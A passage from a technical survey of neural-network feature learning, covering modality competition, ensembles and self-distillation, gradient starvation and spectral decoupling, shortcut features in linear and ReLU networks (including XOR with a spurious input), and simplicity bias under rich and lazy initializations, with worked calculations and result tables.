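The power depends on how much the two features differ in strength. Let s = (d₁/d₂)^(1/(q−2)) be the head start that the weaker feature needs. The proof uses a bound on Gaussian draws proportional to m^(−(s²−1))/s and treats s as a constant. If the stronger feature is twice as large and q = 4, then s = 4 and the power s² − 1 is 15. With ten neurons (m = 10), the guaranteed probability is of order 10⁻¹⁵ or less.

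The actual probability is higher, and we can calculate it from the winning condition. The table assumes q = 4, independent Gaussian starting weights, and two features that appear in every example of the class. δ compares the features' sizes, as it did when they correlated perfectly with the label.

| Neurons per class in each modality | Seeds on which the weaker feature wins (δ = 0.1) | Seeds on which the weaker feature wins (δ = 0.5) | δ needed for the stronger feature to win on 99% of seeds |
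|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 2% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 19% | about 3 in a billion | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 8% | practically never | 0.16 |

Width matters because the best of many random draws is more predictable than the best of a few. The best of ten alignments typically varies by 38% of its average from seed to seed, compared with 11% for the best of 1,000. A small advantage in size still leaves much to chance at any of these widths, but a twofold advantage almost always decides the winner with 100 neurons. The proven floor is therefore compatible with a win that is deterministic in practice.

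The threshold also depends on q. A size ratio of a₁/a₂ is equivalent to a head start of (a₁/a₂)^(q/(q−2)), so with q = 3 the δ needed with ten neurons falls from 0.56 to 0.42. When the features are exactly tied, the chance is 50% at any width.

### The cost of joint training

Modality competition can make a network with two inputs less accurate than a network with one. Let μᵣ be the fraction of examples in which modality r doesn't contain enough information to identify the class, and let pᵣ be its probability of winning, averaged over the classes. Huang and colleagues proved that the test error after joint training is close to

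p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂.

For example, suppose that titles are insufficient for 2% of products and photographs for 6%, and that titles win in 80% of the classes. The joint network's error is then 2.8%, compared with 2% for a network trained on titles alone. The photographs could identify many of the products with uninformative titles, but the network never learned the photographic feature in the classes where titles won.

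They also tested each encoder separately after joint training. With a non-negligible probability, an encoder's test error is at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Huang and colleagues call this almost random guessing, but random guessing has an error of 1 − 1/K. With 100 classes, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 1%, while random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time.

Their experiment used about 600,000 products from an internal data set, each with a photograph and a title. They trained one transformer on the images, one on the text, and a joint model that added the two encoders' outputs. The text-only model was more accurate than the joint model. They then froze the encoders from joint training and tested each modality alone. For some classes, including "fabric" and "business", the image encoder's accuracy fell to zero, although an image model trained separately could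 recognize some of those products. Joint training had stopped the image encoder from learning features it could have learned alone. This doesn't show that chance decided which modality the joint model relied on, since text may have had the stronger signal in those classes on every seed.

The winning condition suggests that multiplying the weaker modality's initial weights by s would give both modalities equal odds, but each class would still have only one winner. Training each encoder separately first would instead let both start joint training with the relevant features already learned. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason pretrained encoders work well in multimodal systems, though their experiment didn't test it.

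### Ensembles of learned and fixed features

Ensembles also improve models whose features never change, so an accuracy gain alone doesn't show that networks learned different features. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore compared ordinary networks with kernel versions, which are lazy by construction. Each seed gives a kernel model a different set of features, and training doesn't change them.

They trained ten models separately and averaged their outputs. They also trained the combined model from the start, with one loss for all the members. The table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. ResNets are a standard family of image networks.

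| Model | Single | Ensemble of ten | Members trained together | Distilled from the ensemble | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 68.88% | 73.74% | 73.14% |
| ResNet-28-10 (much wider) | 81.51% | 84.69% | 81.83% (four members) | 83.81% | 83.56% |
| Kernel version of ResNet10-4 | 31.90% | 38.32% | 41.47% | 31.38% | 27.64% |

For the kernel model, training the ensemble's members together worked better than training them separately and then averaging them. Ten sets of fixed features contain more useful combinations than one set, and joint training can search all of them. A single kernel model could not gain the ensemble's advantage through distillation because its fixed features did not include the ones it needed.

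ResNet-34 showed the opposite pattern. The ensemble gained about five percentage points over a single network, but training the members together lost almost three. The multi-view model explains why joint training would bring no gain. Members trained together share one loss and therefore one residual, so once one member learns headlights, too little residual remains for the others to learn wheels. Members trained separately each have their own residual, so what one learns doesn't affect the others. A single ResNet recovered part of the ensemble's gain through distillation, so it had the capacity to learn better features than ordinary training gave it.

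The theory predicts no gain from joint training but doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. Part of the drop may come from the optimizer, because Allen-Zhu and Li trained the average of the ten networks with the usual settings, which gives each member a tenth of the gradient it would receive alone. The widest networks showed no drop. Four ResNet-28-10s trained together reached 81.83%, slightly above the single-network average of 81.51% but well below the ensemble.

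The kernel and ResNet rows are not directly comparable. The models differ in depth, optimizer and image preprocessing, and the single-model figure is the best of ten runs for the kernel model but an average for the ResNets. The order of the results within each row still supports the claim that the networks' advantage comes from learning features instead of selecting from a fixed set. But the experiment never varied the initialization scale of an ordinary ResNet, so it doesn't show at what scale the seed begins to determine which feature is learned, or whether the odds stay constant below that scale. The fixed features of a kernel model can also compete, since learning one can leave little gradient for another, but the seed doesn't shape those features during training.

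Two further results fit the multi-view account. The accuracy of single ResNet-34s had a standard deviation of only 0.43 percentage points, far less than the ensemble's gain, so the ensemble was not simply making up for a few bad runs. An ensemble of ten distilled ResNet-34s reached 75.60%, only two points above a typical distilled network and below the original ensemble. The theory predicts this if distillation has already taught each network most of the features.

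Allen-Zhu and Li also report that ensembles brought almost no gain on artificial data drawn from Gaussian distributions, which lack the multi-view structure. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they compared each ensemble with the best of its ten members. Accuracies on these data typically varied by 0.5 to 1 percentage points between seeds, so the best member should beat the average one by about 0.8 to 1.5 points. An ensemble could improve on the average member by that much and still show no gain in this comparison.

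### Splitting the channels

Allen-Zhu and Li tested more directly whether real images contain several usable features per class. They trained new networks on the internal activity of an already trained ResNet, whose many channels respond to different patterns. In one version, they divided the channels into eight groups and trained one new network on each. If each class has many redundant features, a network should still do fairly well with an eighth of the channels.

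In one test with ResNet-28-2, the input had 64 channels. Networks trained on all of them averaged 76.12% accuracy, and those trained on only eight averaged 69.21%. The gap was much smaller between ensembles of eight networks, which reached 79.63% when every network had the full input and 78.20% when each had a different eighth of it. In the much wider ResNet-28-10, the ensemble with partial inputs did slightly better than the one with full inputs, at 83.53% compared with 83.10%.

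In a second version of the test, Allen-Zhu and Li averaged the 64 channels in groups of eight instead of splitting them, so every network received the same kind of reduced input. Single networks did about as well as before, at 68.85%, but their ensemble reached only 72.90%. Much of the recovery in the first version therefore came from giving the networks different channels. The test is good evidence that different parts of the network's internal activity can identify the same class, though it is no evidence that the seed decides which part a network uses when all the channels are available.

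Heat maps of ten ResNet-34s give more direct evidence of the seed's effect. They show that different networks used different parts of the same car pictures to classify them. But the heat maps only illustrate this for a few pictures, and they don't measure how likely any particular feature is to win.

### Repeated self-distillation

In the multi-view account of self-distillation, a student network learns its teacher's features and adds some of its own, so it should pass a larger set on to its own student. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) tested this prediction. With two equally strong features per class, the share a network has learned would rise from one half to three quarters after one round and to seven eighths after two, halving the error from missing features each time.

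They ran three rounds on CIFAR-10 with two architectures, ResNet18 and the older VGG16, with and without heavy data augmentation (random changes to the training images), and with three different weights on the true labels. The first round usually improved accuracy, but later rounds did not do so consistently. In one setting without augmentation, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 95.57% to 95.84%, then fell to 95.60% and 95.59%. In one setting with augmentation, it rose in every round, from 97.15% to 97.24%, 97.39% and 97.44%. VGG16's accuracy fell slightly in every round in one of its settings.

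The differences are small compared with the noise. If the first gain of 0.27 points in the ResNet18 example came entirely from newly learned features, the next should be about 0.13 points, while the standard deviation over three runs was between 0.10 and 0.17. The results therefore can't rule out a small second gain in every setting, but accuracy returned almost to its original level, which is hard to explain if the set of features was growing. Allen-Zhu and Li had also found that repeating self-distillation added very little.

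Pham and colleagues propose instead that self-distillation leads training to flatter minima, where the loss changes less when the weights move slightly. In line with this, SAM, a training method that seeks flat minima directly, reached 96.25% with ResNet18 without augmentation, more than any round of self-distillation. With augmentation, the two methods were about equal. Flat minima could explain why students improve even if no missing features are transferred. They would not explain why training ten ResNet-34s together does worse than averaging them after separate training. The theorem that a single network learns one feature per class also doesn't depend on how distillation works.

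## Gradient starvation: competition when the features are fixed

Lazy training can still leave a feature with little influence on the prediction. In the diagonal network with large starting weights, two redundant features split the prediction in a fixed ratio, but that ratio can be very uneven. With equal starting weights, a feature with a tenth of the other's signal strength supplies only 1% of the prediction. The ratio stays fixed only if both features predict the label on every training example. When one feature covers more examples than the other, it can use up the residual that would train the other, even though no internal feature changes. Researchers call this gradient starvation.

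### How a confident prediction cuts off the gradient

For a label y of +1 or −1 and an output f, the cross-entropy loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = yf.

The example's margin m is positive when the output has the correct sign, and it grows with the network's confidence. The network assigns the correct class probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The residual 1 − p is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.01 when the network is 99% confident, and 0.0001 when it is 99.99% confident. The example never stops contributing to the gradient entirely, but at 99.99% confidence its contribution is 5,000 times smaller than at the start.

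A linear model with two inputs shows how this affects a weaker feature. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let feature 1 equal the label on every example. Feature 2 equals the label on half of the examples and is zero on the rest, so its signal strength is half as large (δ = 0.5). With r(m) = 1/(1 + e^m), gradient flow gives

dw₁/dt = ½ r(w₁ + w₂) + ½ r(w₁) and dw₂/dt = ½ r(w₁ + w₂).

Only examples that contain both features update w₂, and those examples have the larger margin. Suppose both coefficients start at zero and training continues until the model is 99% confident on examples that contain only feature 1. It is then 81% confident on an example that contains only feature 2. Without feature 1, it would be 98.7% confident on that example after the same training time.

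The gap widens with further training. Once w₁ is large, w₂ grows about 1/(1 + e^(w₂)) times as fast as w₁, so w₂ increases only as the logarithm of w₁. Since w₁ grows as log t, where t is training time, w₂ grows only as log log t. By the time feature 1 alone gives 99.99% confidence, feature 2 alone gives 89%.

On examples with both features, feature 2 supplies 33% of the output at the start, 24% at the first of these two points and 19% at the second. Its share would eventually reach zero, so even a linear model tends toward winner-take-all, but far too slowly to reach it in practice. Feature 1 would supply 90% of the output at the 99% point if feature 2 appeared in only about one example in seven, an advantage of δ = 0.86.

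Cross-entropy alone does not cause this starvation, because the ratio of the two weights would never change if both features covered every example. With unequal coverage, squared error suppresses the second feature even more than cross-entropy does. The weight w₂ rises at first, then returns to zero because w₁ = 1 already fits every label.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They studied a two-layer ReLU network trained on data in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only a fraction of them. Under restrictions on the starting weights, the rarer feature's contribution to the output is at most that fraction of the common feature's. If the rarer feature appears in 10% of the examples and training stops at 99.99% confidence, the network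 is at most 72% confident on an example that contains only the rarer feature. This network's weights can move far from their starting values, so starvation can also occur outside lazy training.

Researchers brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats. A network trained on these images classified similarly altered test images perfectly but got only 43.2% of the untouched ones right, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attributed this to brightness appearing more often than features such as whiskers. But the change in brightness also affected the whole image, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a feature's frequency from that of its size.

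Some later papers use the term "gradient starvation" for effects that are not competition. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies it to transformers that learn syntax before meaning, and models the loss as a quadratic with steeper directions for syntax. The error in each of these directions shrinks at its own rate, so the shallower directions are slow whether or not the steeper ones are present. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) studies networks that combine modalities and shows that the gradient reaching the weaker modality's encoder is at most proportional to the shared residual. The stronger modality depends on the same residual, so the bound can explain why the weaker one loses only if the stronger one also learns faster and shrinks the residual first.

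### A condition for starvation in the lazy regime

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a theorem about lazy networks. They placed the network's starting sensitivities, ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀), in a matrix with one row per training example and multiplied each row by the example's label. The singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into patterns, each with three parts:

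- a direction in the space of weights, which they call a feature
- a singular value s, which is the feature's strength
- a coefficient for each example, which gives the amount of the feature in that example

A feature in this sense can mix several properties that a person would name separately, such as colour and shape. The network's response to a feature, z, is the sum of the examples' margins, each multiplied by that example's coefficient.

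Cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights when a network can separate the data perfectly, so Pezeshki and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. They say that feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the trained network's response to feature 2.

The equations separate in two special cases: when all the features are equally strong, and when each example contains only one feature. The theorem adds a small amount of mixing to the second case. There are two features and two groups of examples, and each group contains mostly one feature and a little of the other. If feature 1 is stronger, it starves feature 2. Making feature 1 stronger raises the margin on the examples that are mostly feature 2, which shrinks the residual that feature 2 depends on.

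One of their illustrations has two examples and much stronger mixing, with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6. Feature 2 has a strength of 2, and the weight-decay coefficient is 0.1. According to the equations, tripling the strength of feature 1 from 2 to 6 raises the trained response to that feature from 3.7 to 6.2 and lowers the response to feature 2 by about a third, from 0.53 to 0.36. The starting weights don't affect these values, because the linear model with weight decay has only one optimum.

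### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed replacing weight decay with a penalty of (λ/2)f² on the network's output, which they call spectral decoupling. The loss on each example is then lowest where

1 − p = λm.

With λ = 0.01, the best margin is about 3.4 for every example, regardless of feature strength. The loss rises if a strong feature pushes some margins beyond this value, so training can lower the loss by using other features on the remaining examples.

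They tested the penalty on several image tasks. The table gives the accuracies.

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean images | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, images altered slightly to cause errors | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, images altered in the same way | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Coloured digits, with the colours reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour in CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

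In the coloured-digit task, the network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label on 80% to 90% of the training images but on only 10% of the test images. The network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour. Both networks were right 9.4% of the time on coloured images with the digits removed, which shows that the penalised network had learned colour too. But the penalised network was much less confident on these images, so when a digit was present, its shape could outweigh the colour.

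This task is a weak test of starvation because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Shape could predict at most 75% of the labels, so colour was the more reliable feature during training, and a network could have preferred it for that reason alone. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose each method's settings using the reversed test images, which a user would not normally have.

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. A variant of the penalty with four tuned settings roughly doubled accuracy on the worst group, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Later work reached 72.8% worst-group accuracy with ordinary training by tuning the learning rate and weight decay, so the comparison probably overstates how much of the original error came from starvation.

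All of these experiments used networks in the rich regime. They show that a penalty derived for lazy networks also works outside the lazy regime, but they don't test the theorem.

### A shortcut outside the starvation condition

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a linear example that the theorem doesn't cover. One input always equals the label. A second input, the shortcut, has size 10 and agrees with the label on 90% of the training examples. Another 298 inputs are random noise. A linear model could classify every example correctly using only the first input.

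After training on 1,000 examples for 50,000 epochs, such a model reached 100% training accuracy, but less than 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most examples and memorized the noise in the exceptions. A network with one hidden layer of 200 units also did worse than chance on the test data.

The starvation theorem assumes that each example contains mostly one feature, which makes different examples nearly orthogonal. Here, two inputs with the same label and shortcut value have an inner product of 101, excluding noise, so the theorem can't explain the result.

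Puli and colleagues explain it in terms of margins. When a linear model separates the classes, long training with cross-entropy leads to the direction of the max-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Using only the reliable input requires a weight of 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 gives the same output.

The shortcut gives the exceptions a margin of −1, so the noise weights must add 2 to each to bring it to 1. With d noise inputs, correcting k exceptions this way adds about 4k/d to the squared length of the weight vector. For 10 exceptions and 1,000 noise inputs, that is 0.04, and the shortcut adds 0.01. Even allowing for the noise weights' effect on other examples, the total is far below the 1 required to use the reliable input.

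They proved that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the reliable input when there are few exceptions, many inputs and a large enough shortcut. The constants in the proof are so large that 100 exceptions would require hundreds of millions of inputs, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem that the effect occurs at ordinary sizes.

If there are more examples than inputs, only the reliable input can give every example exactly the same margin. Puli and colleagues therefore tested several losses that penalise margins above a chosen value. Spectral decoupling is one of them, and a linear model trained with it reached 100% test accuracy in the example above. With ResNet-50 image networks and a language model, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA, from 70.8% to 80.5% on photographs of birds, and from 60.1% to 69.9% on online comments.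 These figures are averages over only two seeds.

The two explanations are compatible in a looser sense, because the margin argument identifies the solution that training approaches and the residual explains how training gets there. The large shortcut grows first, memorization fits the exceptions, and little residual remains for the reliable input. Memorization also left little residual for the losing feature in the multi-view model, where the seed could determine which feature won. In the linear model, the data determine the winner, because training approaches the same max-margin direction from any starting weights.

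### Reliable features against available ones

A network can prefer a shortcut even when it is trained without cross-entropy. The experiments by Hermann and colleagues on predictivity and availability used squared error, which does not push margins to grow without limit.

They generated two features whose averages depended on the class, and set how often the sign of each matched the label. They then multiplied each feature by an amplitude and placed it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional input. After training on 3,200 examples, they tested the network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. Their score for shortcut bias compares how closely the network's answers follow each feature, then subtracts the same quantity for the statistically best classifier. A score of zero means the network uses the shortcut exactly as much as that classifier does, and the maximum is 1.

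When both features predicted 90% of the labels, networks preferred the one with the larger amplitude. If the difference in amplitude was large enough, they preferred the larger feature even when it was less predictive, and the bias was 0.53 in one such case. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce the bias, which grows with depth.

The same pattern appeared in images. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, ResNet-18 relied on the circle more than the best classifier would, even if its colour was less predictive. In composite photographs of birds, the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, but networks still relied heavily on the background. Enlarging the bird or removing patches of the background made them rely more on the bird.

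Linear models showed little bias because neither feature was perfectly predictive. With imperfect features, squared error has a single best solution, and doubling a feature's amplitude halves its coefficient. Amplitude then affects how quickly the model learns a feature but not how much the trained model relies on it. But when two features are perfectly redundant, a linear model favours the larger one.

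Hermann and colleagues also used the NTK to compare wide two-layer networks, assuming little variation within each class. They calculated how much a slight change in one feature's amplitude changes the network's output. The ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplitude and class average, which is close to signal strength. The calculation gives only the direction of the bias, because it uses a simplified kernel and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative.

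They proved that the two sensitivities are equal in linear networks and concluded that these networks are unbiased. That conclusion is too strong in the setting of the proof. In their formula, changing a feature's amplitude only rescales the whole output, so the sensitivities are automatically equal. But each feature's contribution is proportional to the square of its product, so a feature with twice the product contributes four times as much.

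### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Under squared error, lazy training learns each eigenfunction of the NTK separately, at a speed set by its eigenvalue. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon define features as these eigenfunctions and ask which ones correspond to shortcuts.

They analysed a linear network on data that form clusters. Cluster k contains a fraction πₖ of the examples, and its average is a vector of length ℓₖ. If the averages are at right angles, each one defines an eigenfunction with eigenvalue

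v + πₖℓₖ²,

where v is the average variance within the clusters. A shortcut that most examples share creates large clusters, so the network learns it first.

Large clusters also keep more influence after training has finished. The final coefficient for cluster k has magnitude

πₖℓₖ / (v + πₖℓₖ²).

Suppose one cluster contains 90% of the examples, another contains 10%, and both averages have length 1. Both coefficients are 1 when there is no variance within the clusters, but they fall to 0.47 and 0.09 when the variance v is 1, so the larger cluster has about five times the influence. Variance within clusters penalizes the use of a direction that helps only a few examples.

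This result holds under squared error, so maximising margins can't be its cause. Lim and colleagues also proved that the coefficients approach the same ratios as under squared error when the output penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very large. Equalising margins therefore doesn't always remove a shortcut. It removed the shortcut in Puli and colleagues' example because one input carried the label without any noise, so a linear model could give every example the same margin. No linear model can do this when there is variation in every cluster.

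The theory was tested on real images by further training a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The test compared how well the true labels and "shortcut labels" lined up with the top eigenvectors of the network's NTK on 500 training images. After 1,000 training steps with cross-entropy, the shortcut labels scored higher by 0.020 on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 0.016 over five runs. On the bird photographs the difference was 0.015, but the standard deviation was 0.045. The clearest difference was on coloured digits, where a smaller network gave 0.098 with a standard deviation of 0.013.

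The shortcut labels for the real photographs were chosen by looking at the trained network's predictions, which partly explains why they matched those predictions well. The measure also failed in one test with smaller birds. The network's final predictions followed the background, yet labels based on the background aligned less well with the kernel than the true labels did. The network had first learned to call every bird a landbird, the more common class, and the measure mainly reflected this earlier shortcut.

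### Why lazy competition does not amplify luck

Both squared error and cross-entropy are convex functions of a linear model's weights. If θ and θ′ are the weights of two runs with the same fixed features and loss L, gradient flow gives

d/dt ‖θ − θ′‖² = −2(∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′))·(θ − θ′),

and convexity ensures that the right-hand side is never positive. Two runs that start at different points therefore never move further apart. A head start may persist, as it does between perfectly redundant features, but training can't enlarge it. In chains of three or more layers with small starting weights, training turned a lead of 1% into almost the entire prediction.

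A real lazy network also draws its fixed features at random, so a different seed gives a different kernel. In narrow networks, this can change which feature supplies more of the prediction. But the effect on the split is proportionate. If the kernel happens to be 1% larger for one of two tied features, that feature supplies 50.25% of the prediction. As width increases, the random differences average out. In the infinite-width limit, every seed gives the same kernel, so the outcome depends on the data and the architecture.

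A feature that wins on every seed is not evidence of lazy training, because it may just be much easier to learn than the others. This was the case for colour in the experiment with coloured digits. The networks were in the rich regime, yet colour evidently won in all ten runs, since the accuracy of ordinary training had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. To tell the regimes apart, an experiment needs features that are almost equally easy to learn. A wide lazy network should then rely on them in similar proportions on every seed, while a deep network with small starting weights should rely mostly on one feature, which should vary between seeds.

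Pretrained weights can still change which feature wins in lazy training, because they change the kernel. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on images in which the animal's colour predicted the label 95% of the time. With random starting weights, the kernel aligned better with the colour labels than with the true labels, and the network relied on colour. With weights pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats, the kernel aligned better with the true labels, and the network relied more on the animal itself.

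## A simple shortcut against a more complex rule in ReLU networks

Most of the competing features so far differed in size, frequency or starting weights, but a network could compute each one as a weighted sum of the inputs. Other rules need more computation. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"). Each of its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is either +1 or −1, and the label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they agree.

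No weighted sum can separate the two classes. If the score is b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the scores for the two cases where the inputs differ add up to 2b, and so do the scores for the two cases where they agree. A correct classifier would need the first total to be positive and the second to be negative. Each input alone also has zero correlation with the label, so its signal strength is zero. Any rival input with a nonzero correlation would have an advantage of δ = 1, the largest possible.

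A ReLU network can still learn XOR. Four hidden neurons are enough to compute ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|), which equals the label. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds such a solution when x₁ and x₂ are two of d inputs. The number of examples it needs is proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors.

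### XOR with a shortcut

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) adds a shortcut to this problem. A third input, x₃, equals the label except on a fraction λ of the examples, so its correlation with the label is 1 − 2λ. The other d − 3 inputs are random noise. Both layers of a two-layer network train at once on the logistic loss, with a new batch of examples at every step, so the network can't memorize the examples where x₃ differs from the label. Each neuron starts with an input weight vector w of length α in a random direction and an output weight a of +α or −α.

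While the output is close to zero, the gradient from the data changes the shortcut weight w₃ at the rate (½ − λ)a. This rate is the shortcut's correlation times the output weight a, halved because the neuron is active on about half of the examples.

The push on XOR works differently. Let s be the size of the neuron's component in the direction useful for XOR, which is x₁ − x₂ for a neuron with a positive output weight. It grows at the rate

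(√2/4) · |a| · P,

where P is the probability that reversing both x₁ and x₂ would switch the neuron on or off. A neuron detects XOR only through this switching, because everywhere else it is linear. At the start, s is about α/√d and the other inputs contribute an amount of order α, so P is only about 1/√d. The shortcut weight also starts at about α/√d, but its push is proportional to the whole output weight.

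As w₃ grows, x₃ increasingly determines whether the neuron is active, and reversing x₁ and x₂ rarely changes that. Let r be w₃ divided by the length of the noise part of w, and suppose that this length stays roughly constant. For small s, dividing one growth rate by the other gives

d(ln s)/dr ≈ φ(r)/(½ − λ),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The area under φ from zero to infinity is ½, so the XOR component grows by a total factor of only e^(1/(1−2λ)) before the shortcut takes over the neuron. That factor is 2.7 for a perfect shortcut, 3.5 at λ = 0.1 and 7.4 at λ = 0.25.

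To compete with the shortcut, the XOR component has to grow by a factor of about √d, which is 10 when d = 100. By this rough calculation, the shortcut captures a typical neuron whenever its correlation with the label exceeds 2/ln d. For 100 inputs, that is a correlation above 0.43, or λ below 0.28. The initialization scale cancels out of this threshold, as it did in the race between deep chains.

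### The phases and the theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases. In the first, which lasts about √(log d/d)/η steps at learning rate η, every shortcut weight whose sign differs from that of its neuron's output weight flips to match it. In the second, which lasts about log log d/η steps, the shortcut weights grow exponentially until they dominate every neuron. The XOR component also grows during this phase, but from a push smaller by a factor of √d.

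The third phase takes up most of training. The network's margins are now nearly equal and opposite: positive on the majority of examples, where the shortcut is right, and negative on the minority, where it is wrong. At each step, a shortcut weight changes by about

η w₃ (1 − λ − p), where p is the network's confidence at a margin of average size.

Growth slows as p approaches 1 − λ. The XOR component barely grows, because the majority examples have little residual left and x₃ determines which neurons are active.

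The main theorem covers what the paper calls maximal correlation, where λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows. With probability approaching 1 over the starting weights and the data, the network classifies almost every majority example correctly and almost every minority example incorrectly. The shortcut therefore wins almost regardless of the random starting weights, though the theorem describes the network at one particular time in training, not after unlimited training.

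That time depends on α. If α is one over a power of log d, the result holds after about log d/(η log log d) steps, slightly fewer than the log d/η in Glasgow's analysis of XOR alone. If α is one over a power of d, the time rises to log d/η steps, but the theorem then requires much larger batches, and such small weights would also slow the learning of XOR alone. Neither case exactly matches a run in which the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut. The proof requires small starting weights, and the simulations used scales of 0.01 or less, so neither shows what happens as α rises toward the lazy regime.

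### When the shortcut fails more often

If λ stays fixed as d grows, the shortcut weights stop growing once the network's confidence matches the shortcut's reliability. The minority examples then keep a large residual, which can drive the network to learn XOR. In simulations with 100 inputs, 10 neurons and α = 0.01, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that XOR was suppressed at λ = 0.1, but at larger values of λ several neurons learned it around step 500. These neurons had small shortcut weights, while others kept the shortcut. The plots show individual runs, so they don't show how often this happens.

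A simplified model with a single neuron gives a time at which XOR overtakes the shortcut. With the shortcut at its plateau, the XOR component grows exponentially at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

If XOR starts at 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of time at λ = 0.1, 84 at λ = 0.01 and 570 at λ = 0.001. Starting ten times smaller adds about 6, 25 and 167 units, respectively, so in this model a smaller α delays XOR without preventing it. But the model treats an upper bound on XOR's growth as its actual growth, and puts both features in one neuron although the simulations separated them. The times show how much a good shortcut could delay XOR, but they don't prove that XOR eventually overtakes it.

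Earlier experiments support the claim that networks eventually learn the more complex rule. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer networks of 100 neurons on a continual supply of new examples. Both the reliable feature and the shortcut were parities, which are products of several ±1 inputs. Even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the reliable feature perfectly. Learning it generally took longer when the shortcut was simpler or agreed with the label more often, and the shortcut remained in the network afterwards.

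Qiu and colleagues calculated that learning the shortcut shrinks the gradient for the reliable feature to 4λ(1 − λ) of its original size, which is 0.36 at λ = 0.1 and 0.04 at λ = 0.01. This is the factor 1 − c₁² from the earlier linear model, with c₁ = 1 − 2λ. The residual therefore shrinks by the same factor whether the reliable feature is simple or complex, but a complex feature starts with a smaller gradient. With a limited data set, the delay in learning the reliable feature also led to worse final performance.

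### Rich and lazy starts compared

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, compared rich and lazy initializations directly. They define simplicity bias without saying in advance which features are simple. A network has this bias if a small set of directions in the input, P, meets two conditions:

- Taking the P part of one input and everything else from another gives nearly the same output as the first input.
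- A new network trained only on what lies outside P is still accurate.

The second condition ensures that the network is ignoring something useful.

Their theorem for the rich regime concerns infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks whose inputs are independent within each class. One input separates the classes linearly with a margin of at least 1. Any number of others may separate them, but only nonlinearly. If training with cross-entropy converges and some technical conditions hold, the network ends up with two kinds of neuron, both using only the linearly separating input. At infinite width, this limit is the same for every random seed.

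The lazy theorem covers a much narrower case. The linear input is +γ or −γ, while every other input is +1 or −1 in one class and zero in the other. The predicted class depends only on the linear input if γ is at least 7 and less than a small multiple of √d. Because the linear input is at least seven times as large as any other, we can't tell from this result whether the network relies on it because it is simple or because it is large.

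Morwani and colleagues trained a layer of 100 ReLU neurons on the 2,048 outputs of a pretrained ResNet-50. They then combined the P part of one image's outputs with the rest of another's and compared the prediction with both images' labels. Their datasets included Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and Waterbirds, a set of composite bird photographs.

| Data and initialization | Directions in P | Ordinary accuracy | Agreement with the image supplying P | Agreement with the image supplying the rest |
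|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class Imagenette, rich | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Two-class Imagenette, lazy | 1 | 92.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Imagenette, rich | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Imagenette, lazy | 15 | 80.0% | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| Waterbirds, rich | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Waterbirds, lazy | 6 | 90.5% | 89.7% | 62.4% |

With both initializations, the network's predictions depended on few directions. Rich training ended with the weights concentrated in a few directions, while lazy training left them spread out. Morwani and colleagues could take P from the strongest directions in the weights of rich networks but had to search for it with an optimizer for lazy ones, so the numbers of directions in the table are not directly comparable.

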